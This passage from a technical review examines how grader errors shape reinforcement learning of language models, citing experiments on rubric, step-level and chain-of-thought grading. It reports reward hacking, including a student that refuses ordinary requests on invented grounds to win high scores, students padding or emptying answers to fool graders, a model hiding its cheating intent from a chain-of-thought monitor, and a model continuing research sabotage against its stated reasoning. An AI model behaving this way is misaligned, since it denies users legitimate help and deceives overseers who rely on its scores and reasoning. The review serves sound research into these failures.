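|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

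Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest student's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who audits regularly and keeps the best version of the student would gain only a little from this method. It would help more when audits are rare.

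Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both copies are dropped only 25% of the time, so the student can still earn credit for the same habit the other 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group made results worse, lowering the late audit score on medical questions from 28.2 to 27.0.

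### Students that deceive the audit grader

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, followed Gao's design more closely by having the training graders learn from the audit grader. GPT-OSS-120B, the audit grader, scored a large set of responses, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. The Qwen3 models then graded students of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions.

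Some graders gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Every student trained by a grader that did not reason ended up reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible grade of 9 while their audit scores fell. With larger graders, audit scores fell later and usually reached a higher peak first, but neither a KL penalty nor even the 14-billion-parameter grader prevented the fall.

The reasoning graders seemed to solve the problem. They had 4 and 8 billion parameters and had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. The audit scores of the models trained on their grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

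The Llama-3.1-8B student trained with the 4-billion-parameter grader had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text that presented the refusal as the right response. All of the roughly 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B continued to give such responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

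The deception also worked on a different grader and task. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama student scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much more capable o3. It scored 39.1% on the harder general requests. Students based on Qwen models did worse.

The training grader's agreement with the audit grader on fixed responses would not have predicted these outcomes. In the next table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

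| Training grader | Agreement with the audit grader | Result for the students |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Audit score fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Audit score fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the audit grader | 89.3 | High audit score |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the audit grader | 85.9 | High audit score, through deception |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the audit grader's example | 86.0 | Audit score fell |
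| 4 billion, reasoning learned without the audit grader's example | 85.1 | Audit score fell |

The two 4-billion-parameter graders agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, the audit grader, almost equally often, but only the one trained on its reasoning produced students with high audit scores. This grader had probably learned the audit grader's weaknesses along with its standards, so both gave high scores to the same flawed responses. Graders that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each score also led to higher audit scores than those that wrote about 200 or 43.

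An audit grader can therefore miss reward hacking when it shares the training grader's errors. The risk is greatest when one grader learned from the other, but Kohli's panel of nine models suggests that graders from different companies also share many errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the model's responses for a few minutes would have exposed the reward hacking. When an 8-billion-parameter model suddenly scores almost as well as a frontier model, that is also a reason to read its responses.

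### A program, a model or both

When a question has a reference answer, the developer can use either a program or a model to grade responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a program first and then had a model check only the answers the program rejected. The program's acceptances are reliable, and the model can accept correct answers that the program rejected because they were written in an unusual form.

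The student was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and most of the graders had only 1.5 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o audited responses to 1,000 training questions. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of such responses.

| Grader | Student's best average on six mathematics tests | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0% | |
| Program alone | 55.0% | Grades matched the audit |
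| Program and a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% | Grades matched the audit |
| Program and the same model after fine-tuning as a grader | 55.6% | Grades rose away from the audit after about 450 steps |

The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the original on a fixed set of answers. Among answers that the program had rejected, it accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. During training, however, the student began to produce single symbols and long stretches of meaningless text, which this grader accepted, and the student's accuracy eventually collapsed.

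The original model had similar weaknesses. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of answers containing only an empty symbol, while the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their student was not strong enough to exploit the original model. Based on the work on exposure, the student may have written such answers, or the grader may have accepted them, too rarely for training to reinforce them. Each grader was used in only one run, so chance could also explain why the student exploited one and not the other.

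A 3-billion-parameter grader from the xVerify family, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the trick answers in each main category. The student trained with it showed no reward hacking, and the grades it received stayed within 0.004 of the audit throughout. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives the student's text more chances to mislead the grader. Liu and colleagues found instead that their graders resisted simple exploits better when they reasoned. Those graders had no reference answers and had to assess quality themselves, whereas xVerify only has to decide whether two answers match.

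How much a model improves on a program as a grader depends on the form of the answers. On a general science data set, where the program recognised only 47% of right answers, adding a model raised the student's score by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between programs and models when most answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when the answers were complex mathematical objects. It also recommends general-purpose models over fine-tuned graders for such training.

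### How the grader gives its verdict

The format of a grader's verdicts can affect the student model trained on them. Zhang and colleagues tested several formats with two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and two students, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained students on two medical and two science tests, giving eight comparisons for each grader.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, ratings from 0 to 10 produced a better student than true-or-false verdicts in seven of the eight comparisons, but with the 3-billion-parameter grader they did so in only three. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, but they probably helped because they produced fewer ties. A small grader may not be able to make such fine distinctions reliably.

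**The order of critique and verdict.** Students did best, or tied for best, when the grader gave its verdict before its critique in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the small grader. The researchers suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken critique and then base a wrong verdict on it.

That can explain why giving the verdict first beat giving the critique first, but not why it also beat giving a verdict alone. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot change it. Some of the measured advantage may be chance, and any real advantage must come from the different wording of the prompt. Developers could try the same prompt and stop the grader after the verdict, which would save most of the computation.

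These results do not contradict the success of Liu and colleagues' reasoning graders, which had trained on a much larger model's reasoning and wrote hundreds of tokens before scoring. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary models that wrote an explanation without special training.

Checking each criterion in a separate call produced the better student in 10 of 16 comparisons. When the small grader checked all the criteria at once, it accepted more of them, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's grading changed much less, so the separate calls matter more for a small grader.

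How a grader is asked to give its verdict can matter as much as its size. When both graders wrote the critique first and gave true-or-false verdicts, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 0.371 on a test of research questions after training with the small grader and 0.383 after training with the large one. When the small grader gave its verdict first, the student's score rose to 0.414. On the medical tests, training with the large grader still gave slightly higher scores than training with the verdict-first small grader.

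### Why accuracy on fixed answers predicts training value poorly

Accuracy still separates very poor graders from good ones. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of the same name and also used several graders, which had reference answers, to train a 3-billion-parameter student on mathematics with GRPO.

| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
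| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | Clear improvement |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | Clear improvement |

Yan and colleagues say only that weak graders may harm the student. The table's more exact division comes from Gupta and Joshi, who report that graders with 81% accuracy or less made a student worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. The experiment included no grader between these values, so it does not show where the threshold lies. It also does not show that the grader's size makes the difference, since Qwen3-4B is only slightly larger than the student.

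The failure is surprising for a grader with 81.1% accuracy on VerifyBench. Half the answers in VerifyBench are right, so that accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only have slowed the student's improvement. Either the grader did much worse on this student's answers than on VerifyBench, or the student learned to exploit the grader's errors.

Among more accurate graders, accuracy predicts even less about how well the student will train. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader from the xVerify family that was far more accurate than a standard answer-matching program but raised the student's score by only 0.8 points. They also cite a grader with a checklist that did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better students.

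One reason is that an accuracy score counts random and exploitable errors equally. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader made fewer errors overall, but the student could exploit the ones that remained.

Accuracy is also measured one verdict at a time, while GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses. A grader that correctly marks all eight responses as failing a criterion has perfect accuracy on them but gives the student nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues found that a less accurate rating can be more useful if it scores the better attempts slightly higher.

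The measured error rate depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the contentless responses in Zhao and colleagues' test, but an average of only 1.2% of the trick answers in Huang and colleagues' test, which covered 13 kinds. The two tests used different strings, questions and grading prompts, and neither used responses from a student that had trained on Qwen2.5-72B's scores.

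## Experiments that reward the written reasoning

Designers can choose how much a student's reasoning counts towards its grade. In answer-only grading, the grader checks only the final answer. In combined grading, it gives one score for the reasoning and the answer together. In step-level grading, it scores each step, and the algorithm either merges those scores into one grade or gives every step its own advantage. The usual step-level grader is a process reward model, a language model fine-tuned to score steps. Some designs grade only the reasoning. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the grader to rate the reasoning from "very poor" to "excellent" and not to evaluate the answer.

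### Right answers from bad steps

A student simplifying 16/64 might cross out the 6 in the top and bottom and write 1/4, which happens to be right. Answer-only grading gives this full marks, and training then makes the student more likely to use the same invalid method again.

The example comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They examined right answers from a 4-billion-parameter student trained on answer-only grades, and sorted the flaws in its reasoning into six types. One type is the "miracle step", in which the solution wanders and then states the right result without deriving it. The researchers also made the student answer without reasoning. On problems where it had written a miracle step, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other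 flaws. The student had probably memorised some of these answers. As Gupta and Joshi point out, such a response is a false positive only if the designer means the true reward to cover the reasoning.

The other argument for grading the reasoning is that it can help the student learn from hard questions. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student got every answer in its group wrong on 45.6% of the MATH training questions, and on 39.9% after one pass of training. With answer-only grades, the student learns nothing from these groups. A grader that reads the reasoning can still give a higher grade to an attempt that goes wrong in its last line than to one that goes wrong in its first.

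Step-level graders do not always distinguish valid reasoning from a correct final answer. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared step labels made by people with the help of software against the rewards from an answer check and two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. The rewards followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Near misses scored almost as low as complete failures, and lucky guesses scored about as high as good solutions.

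### Plausible writing is easier to learn

A grader has only the text, so it cannot tell whether a step led the student to its conclusion or had no effect on it. A small model can learn to produce headings, confident transitions and a closing "check" much more easily than it can learn the mathematics, so if these features raise the grade at all, training is likely to reinforce them first.

The risk is greatest when the grader can't solve the problem itself. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes this happening without any training. A model repeatedly revised its proofs in response to a grader's objections, and some of the final proofs looked largely or completely correct to the grader but were still flawed. The paper compares this to reward hacking.

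Single steps are also harder to judge than final answers. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a standard training set for process reward models, are wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that step scores are noisier than final-answer scores, and that students can raise their step scores by adding wordy, empty steps.

### When the polished wrong answer wins

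Take the coat problem again, in which the right answer is $66. The grader gives up to 4 points for the answer and up to 6 for the reasoning. The student's eight responses come in four kinds, with two of each:

- a clear solution that reaches $66
- the single line "80 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 66"
- a polished solution that explains at length why 25% off and 10% on make 15% off, and concludes $68
- a muddled solution with a wrong answer

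The grader overlooks the false premise in the polished solution and marks down the single line for showing too little work.

| Response | Answer | Reasoning | Total | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and right | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Terse and right | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Polished and wrong | 0 | 6 | 6 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Muddled and wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

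The totals have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Training on the combined grade slightly encourages the polished but wrong solution and slightly discourages the terse but correct one.

The effect is much larger if the student writes only those two kinds. Suppose four terse right solutions total 5 each and four polished wrong ones total 6 each. The standard deviation is then 0.5, so the right solutions get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones get 1. A difference of one point out of ten is enough to reverse the advantages that answer-only grading would give.

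A designer with a reliable reference answer can prevent wrong answers from outscoring right ones on the strength of their reasoning. One way is to give the final answer more than half of the points. This keeps partial credit when every answer in a group is wrong, but the reasoning score alone then determines how those responses rank. The other way is to award reasoning points only to right answers, which removes partial credit in those groups.

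Grading the reasoning can also have no effect. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a reasoning score cancels out when it is the same for every solution in a group. A grader that scores nearly all reasoning as good comes close to this case.

### Students that learned to please a step-level grader

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on problems from AIME 2024. They tried two process reward models as graders, each as the only source of reward.

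The first grader was a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the student. It estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the researchers used its estimate at the last step as the grade. The grade rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the student's share of right answers never exceeded 3% to 4%.

To find out what the student had learned, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the student's average grade from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered the trained student's average to 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain, so that share of the gain depended on wording.

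The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning. A solution's structure or choice of method can also raise its grade without leading to the right answer. The 43% is uncertain too, because rephrasing alone may lower the grade a little. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter version of the grader, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered their scores by an average of only 0.02.

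The second grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has more than four times as many parameters as the student. It checks each step for mistakes, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the grade. Within 100 training steps, the grade reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The student had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematics, so the grader found no mistakes in it. Once every response in a group consists of this sentence, the grades are all equal, and GRPO no longer pushes the student toward any other answer.

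The Qwen grader had looked safer than the Skywork grader in earlier tests on fixed text. The researchers had searched for 100-token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found for the Skywork grader raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but they found none that worked on the Qwen grader.

The student's grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy, which shows that the graders were flawed. Its low accuracy alone would not show this, because AIME problems are very hard for a student of this size, and it produced almost no correct solutions that any grader could have reinforced.

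### Consulting the step-level grader only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader on an easier dataset, MATH. They trained students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with groups of eight sampled answers per problem. In one set of runs, a program checked the final answers. In another, the whole reward was the product of the grader's scores for each step, so three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 would give a reward of about 0.65.

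Their own method, VeriGate, uses the program whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the step-level grader only if all eight answers are wrong. It then gives each step its own advantage by summing the scores from that step onwards, much as the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does. The table shows the percentage of test problems each student solved.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K, 1.5 billion | MATH-500, 1.5 billion | GSM8K, 7 billion | MATH-500, 7 billion |
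|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 71.1 | 39.8 | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| Step-level grader, one merged score | 31.2 | 14.2 | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| Step-level grader, separate credit for each step | 67.7 | 34.0 | | |
| Program, with a merged score if all answers fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | | |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 92.3 | 62.3 |

The smaller student's GSM8K scores of 71.1% and 31.2% come from two separate runs, not from the beginning and end of one. The damage occurred even though the grader was almost five times the size of this student.

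The 7-billion-parameter student lost almost nothing, but its size may not be the reason. The researchers allowed it longer responses and trained only a small set of added parameters, whereas they trained all the parameters of the smaller student. The larger student could probably also solve more of the problems before training, which would have given the grader more examples of sound reasoning to reward.

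Most of the recovery came from restricting the step-level grader to failed groups. Even with the merged score, this restriction brought the smaller student back to the level it reached with the program. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% for this student is an average of relative gains and comes mainly from two tests on which the student scored low. VeriGate beat the program by 1.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH-500, but Dr. GRPO with the program alone did better than VeriGate on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

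The step-level grader helped on questions where the program gave no useful training signal. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH questions on which the smaller student still got every answer wrong after one pass of ordinary training, and trained new students on these questions alone. The student trained with the program reached 49.4% on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% for the student trained with the step-level grader and 68.0% for the student trained with VeriGate.

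A second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, served as an audit grader. The student trained on merged scores averaged 0.51 from its own grader and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, while the VeriGate student averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both students answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the evidence that VeriGate improved the reasoning depends on Math-Shepherd's scores.

Because VeriGate sums step scores, padding can raise a solution's advantage, although only in groups where every answer is wrong. If every step scores 0.9, the first step of a three-step solution gets a total of 2.7 and the first step of a six-step solution gets 5.4. Taking the lowest score, as Tiwari and colleagues did with the Qwen grader, creates the opposite incentive, to write as little as possible.

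For such groups, a grader can also give written feedback instead of numerical scores. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter student step-by-step critiques of its failed attempts. The student then solved 55% of the questions it had consistently got wrong.

### Dividing one grade among the tokens

A grader that judges only whole responses can still provide step-level credit. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues had the grader give an ordinary verdict on the whole response, then calculated how strongly each of the student's tokens had influenced it. They measured this by how much the probability of the verdict would change with small changes to the grader's internal representation of each token. They then divided the grade among the tokens in proportion to their influence. If a response is graded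 0.8 and one sentence has half the influence, that sentence's tokens share 0.4.

With an 8-billion-parameter student and a frozen copy of it as the grader, the method reached 68.9 on a test of research questions, compared with 65.9 when each response received a single score. A 30-billion-parameter model did the scoring. The calculation identifies the text that influenced the grader, whether or not that text was correct. If a confident phrase had the most influence, it gets most of the reward. The method also needs the grader's parameters, which a paid API does not provide.

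### Large general models that grade whole solutions

The clearest success comes from mathematical proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with groups of 16 to train a 4-billion-parameter student to write proofs for olympiad problems. The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written a marking scheme for each problem. Each scheme divides 7 points among intermediate results, lists claims that earn nothing, and sets deductions or score caps for particular gaps. In preliminary tests, GPT-OSS-20B graded almost as well as the 120-billion-parameter version.

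The student first learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, and then trained on the grades. The table shows the student's scores in percent.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training on grades | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

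Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs for the audit, but it had also written the marking schemes for training, so its scores are not fully independent of the reward. The third test is stronger evidence, because its problems have known final answers and the student gained 10 points there without training on that kind of question. The last stage also taught the student to summarise its progress and continue from the summary, which may explain some of the gains.

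An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and agreed with most of Gemini's grades. Gemini's grades were occasionally higher than the evaluator's, and one was much too high. The researchers found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini. They do not report the same check for GPT-OSS-20B, which graded the student during training.

The marking schemes may partly explain why the results differ from those for the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which mostly rewarded students for including things. A scheme that lists errors to penalise is harder to satisfy by writing more. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of rubric with the same student and grader.

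Mang and colleagues also got good results by grading full solutions against a rubric for each question, although they used PPO and a grader with 4 billion parameters, the same size as the student. The grader had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. The share of problems with at least one solution that was right in both answer and reasoning was 26.7% after answer-only training and 62.6% after training on the rubric grades. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer derivations give more chances for mistakes.

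Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the reasoning was sound, so the audit may share the training grader's errors. Human annotators checked a sample and found that Gemini did not favour the rubric-trained student. However, 17.6% of the right answers that the grader scored 10 out of 10 had flawed reasoning.

Other reports of success are harder to interpret. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained on GPT-OSS-20B's grades improved from 26.1% to 71.7% on new questions, but GPT-OSS-20B also graded the test, so reward hacking could explain some of the gain. *H$^2$R* (2026) checks for reward hacking by counting wrong answers that get a high score for their reasoning. Some of those answers may be nearly right and deserve partial credit, so the count probably overstates the amount of hacking.

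### Does rewarded reasoning remain an honest record?

Developers also use written reasoning to look for misbehaviour. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they respond, and people or other models can read it for signs such as a plan to cheat on a test. This is useful only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is actually doing.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training rewards a model's written reasoning. A language model checked a student's chain of thought on programming tasks for intentions to cheat, which the student often stated openly. When the researchers made this check part of the reward, the student could learn to stop stating the intention while continuing to cheat.

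This can happen because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Suppose two responses cheat successfully and only one mentions it in its chain of thought. A grader that relies on the chain of thought penalises that response, so the other gets the higher advantage. Training reduces cheating only to the extent that the grader also catches cheating that the chain of thought doesn't mention, or that honest work gets a higher grade.

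If a model writes a chain of thought and a separate proof for the reader, a developer can grade the proof without showing the grader the chain of thought. Many of the small students in this section write only one text, so rewarding their solutions also rewards the only reasoning anyone can inspect.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee that it shows how the student reached its answer. Mang and colleagues found miracle steps in a student trained only on final answers, and the written steps in those solutions probably did not produce the answer. Their rubric grades made miracle steps rarer, but the experiment does not rule out that the student achieved this by writing plausible derivations around answers it had memorised.

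### What developers say about grading the chain of thought

OpenAI has had a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), it calls such grading "one of the clearest risks to monitorability", because a model may learn to write misleading reasoning to satisfy the reward. It also disclosed that some training runs had graded the chain of thought by accident. A new automated system found the error, which affected models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. In a May 2026 announcement, which traeai (2026) reproduces, OpenAI described the amount of accidental grading as limited and said that it avoids "penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL".

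OpenAI showed an early draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomes the disclosure and reports that OpenAI changed the draft to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's account of the model, the code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning cases. Anthropic said it was unsure of the size of the effect. The commentary also describes training cases in which the model considered how a grader would score its work without writing this in its chain of thought.

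Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting such errors recur. It adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought, so preventing these errors had not been among the company's top safety priorities. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI's disclosure shows that it had not always done so.

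It is still unclear whether these accidents made the models' reasoning less honest. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes a test in which Mythos Preview had to continue a task that already contained small acts of research sabotage. An earlier version of the model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions were much more likely than those of the older models to contradict its written reasoning. But the models differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of grading the chain of thought would require comparing two training runs that are otherwise identical.

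## Experiments that keep the grader and change the optimiser

A developer who cannot get a better grader can still change how training uses the grades. Researchers measure the effect of such a change by training two copies of the same student on the same questions with the same grader, but with one setting of the algorithm changed. Any difference in the true reward comes from that setting or from chance.

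Settings that average out random grading errors may not help when the model being trained can exploit an error. If the grader gives higher grades to answers containing a certain phrase in every group, averaging won't remove that bias, and an algorithm that learns well from noisy grades will also learn to use the phrase.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a lone accepted response, which on a hard question may be a false positive. Some algorithms give it even more weight. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford University course report by Budianu and Bejar, discusses one of these, Maximum Likelihood RL (MaxRL). When the grader accepts $K$ of $G$ responses, MaxRL gives each accepted one a weight of $(G-K)/K$. The table compares the weights for a group of eight.

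| Algorithm | One response accepted | Four responses accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| MaxRL | 7.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |

Judging by these formulas alone, Dr. GRPO should suffer least from false positives on hard questions, and MaxRL most. El Mansouri and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO experimentally. They trained a student model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K with five answers per group. The graders were two much larger reward models, whose scores they converted to 1 or 0. The table gives the share of test problems the student solved.

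| Source of the grades | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama-based reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.5% | 72.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, 7 billion parameters | 72.4% | 70.9% |

GRPO did better than Dr. GRPO with every source of grades, including the exact check, so its lead has little to do with grading errors. However, it lost more when AceMath replaced the exact check (6.0 points against 3.4). AceMath mostly errs by rejecting right answers, and this student gets most GSM8K problems right, so a wrongly rejected response is likely to be the only one rejected in its group. GRPO gives its largest penalties to such responses, so its larger loss is consistent with the formula, but the comparison rests on single runs.

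Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weighting, but it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the grades. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong grades is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages, while the KL penalty stays the same. This may explain part of GRPO's lead.

Dropping the division did not protect against exploitable errors in the one test described so far. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted triggers produced the same pattern under Dr. GRPO as under DAPO.

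PPO computes advantages with a value model instead of a group of responses, so a wrong grade on one response does not change the other responses' advantages, at least until the value model has learned from it. But a value model can also learn that a trigger leads to high grades, and it would then assign the credit to the trigger's tokens instead of spreading it over the response. PPO might therefore resist scattered errors better than GRPO but learn a trigger faster. Both effects are inferences from the formulas. The PPO runs of Lv and colleagues and the GRPO runs of Plesner and colleagues both kept most of their improvement with grades reversed on 40% of questions or groups, but they used different students and tasks, so the results are not directly comparable.

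### Scores against comparisons

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows tiny score gaps turning into large advantages in image generation. It used a version of GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, which produced eight images for each prompt. A grader called UnifiedReward scored each image separately and gave nearly equal scores to images for the same prompt. Its scores rose steadily during training while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With a different grader, HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated.

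Wang and colleagues call the cause an "illusory advantage". They argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only slow the damage, since training would still optimise for small increases in an unreliable score. They instead compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its grade. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the trained models on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts.

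| Grades during training | Overall | Text in images | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 61.3 | 32.2 | 30.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 34.4 | 32.1 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.5 | 47.1 | 44.1 |

The gap was smaller on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark from other researchers. The model scored 48.2 before training, 50.2 after training on UnifiedReward's scores, and 51.9 after training on win rates.

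The comparison does not isolate the effect of win rates, because the grader changed too. UnifiedReward-Think reasons before it chooses, and it may be the better judge of images. Wang and colleagues credit win rates with spreading the grades more widely, but GRPO divides by the spread, which cancels that benefit. A group of nearly identical images still gets full-sized advantages if the grader ranks them. Win rates can help if the grader orders close pairs more reliably than it scores them, and a strict ranking also keeps any single image's grade from being far above the rest. Neither effect removes a bias, so a grader that prefers the darker image in every pair would still teach the student to make dark images.

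Three additional image-quality models, not used in training, also audited the results. All three scored the HPSv2 student higher than the untrained model, even though the student's images were oversaturated and followed the prompts less well, so a developer relying on those three would have judged the run a success.

### More responses per question

A larger group gives a steadier estimate of the baseline and reduces the effect of each wrong grade. When the group grows from eight responses to 64, the advantage of a lone false positive rises from 2.65 to 7.94, but its contribution to the update, which is the advantage divided by the group size, falls from 0.33 to 0.12.

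In the GSM8K experiments of *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stayed behind even with many more responses per question. Extra responses may help even less with real graders, because their errors are correlated. At the correlation Xin measured, going from eight responses to 64 raises the effective number of independent responses only from 1.7 to 1.9.

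Larger groups are probably harmful when the grader has exploitable errors. If 0.2% of responses contain a trigger, 1.6% of groups of eight will have at least one, compared with 12% of groups of 64. The student also writes eight times as many triggers per step, unless the developer uses fewer questions, and Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula counts those triggers. This is also an inference, because they kept the number of responses per step fixed.

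### Dropping uniform groups

DAPO's filter discards groups in which every grade is the same. Zhu and Kang tested it because it might also remove some grading failures, but it seems unlikely to remove false positives. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong responses at random. It rejects all eight in 66% of groups, and the filter discards these correctly graded groups. In nearly all of the remaining 34%, the grader accepts at least one wrong response and rejects the others, so the filter keeps the group.

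Uniform groups contribute nothing even without the filter, so removing them doesn't change the proportion of misleading groups among those that affect the student. But DAPO refills the batch, so each update contains more groups that affect the student, both misleading and not. The filter makes training faster but doesn't make the grades more reliable.

### Clipping

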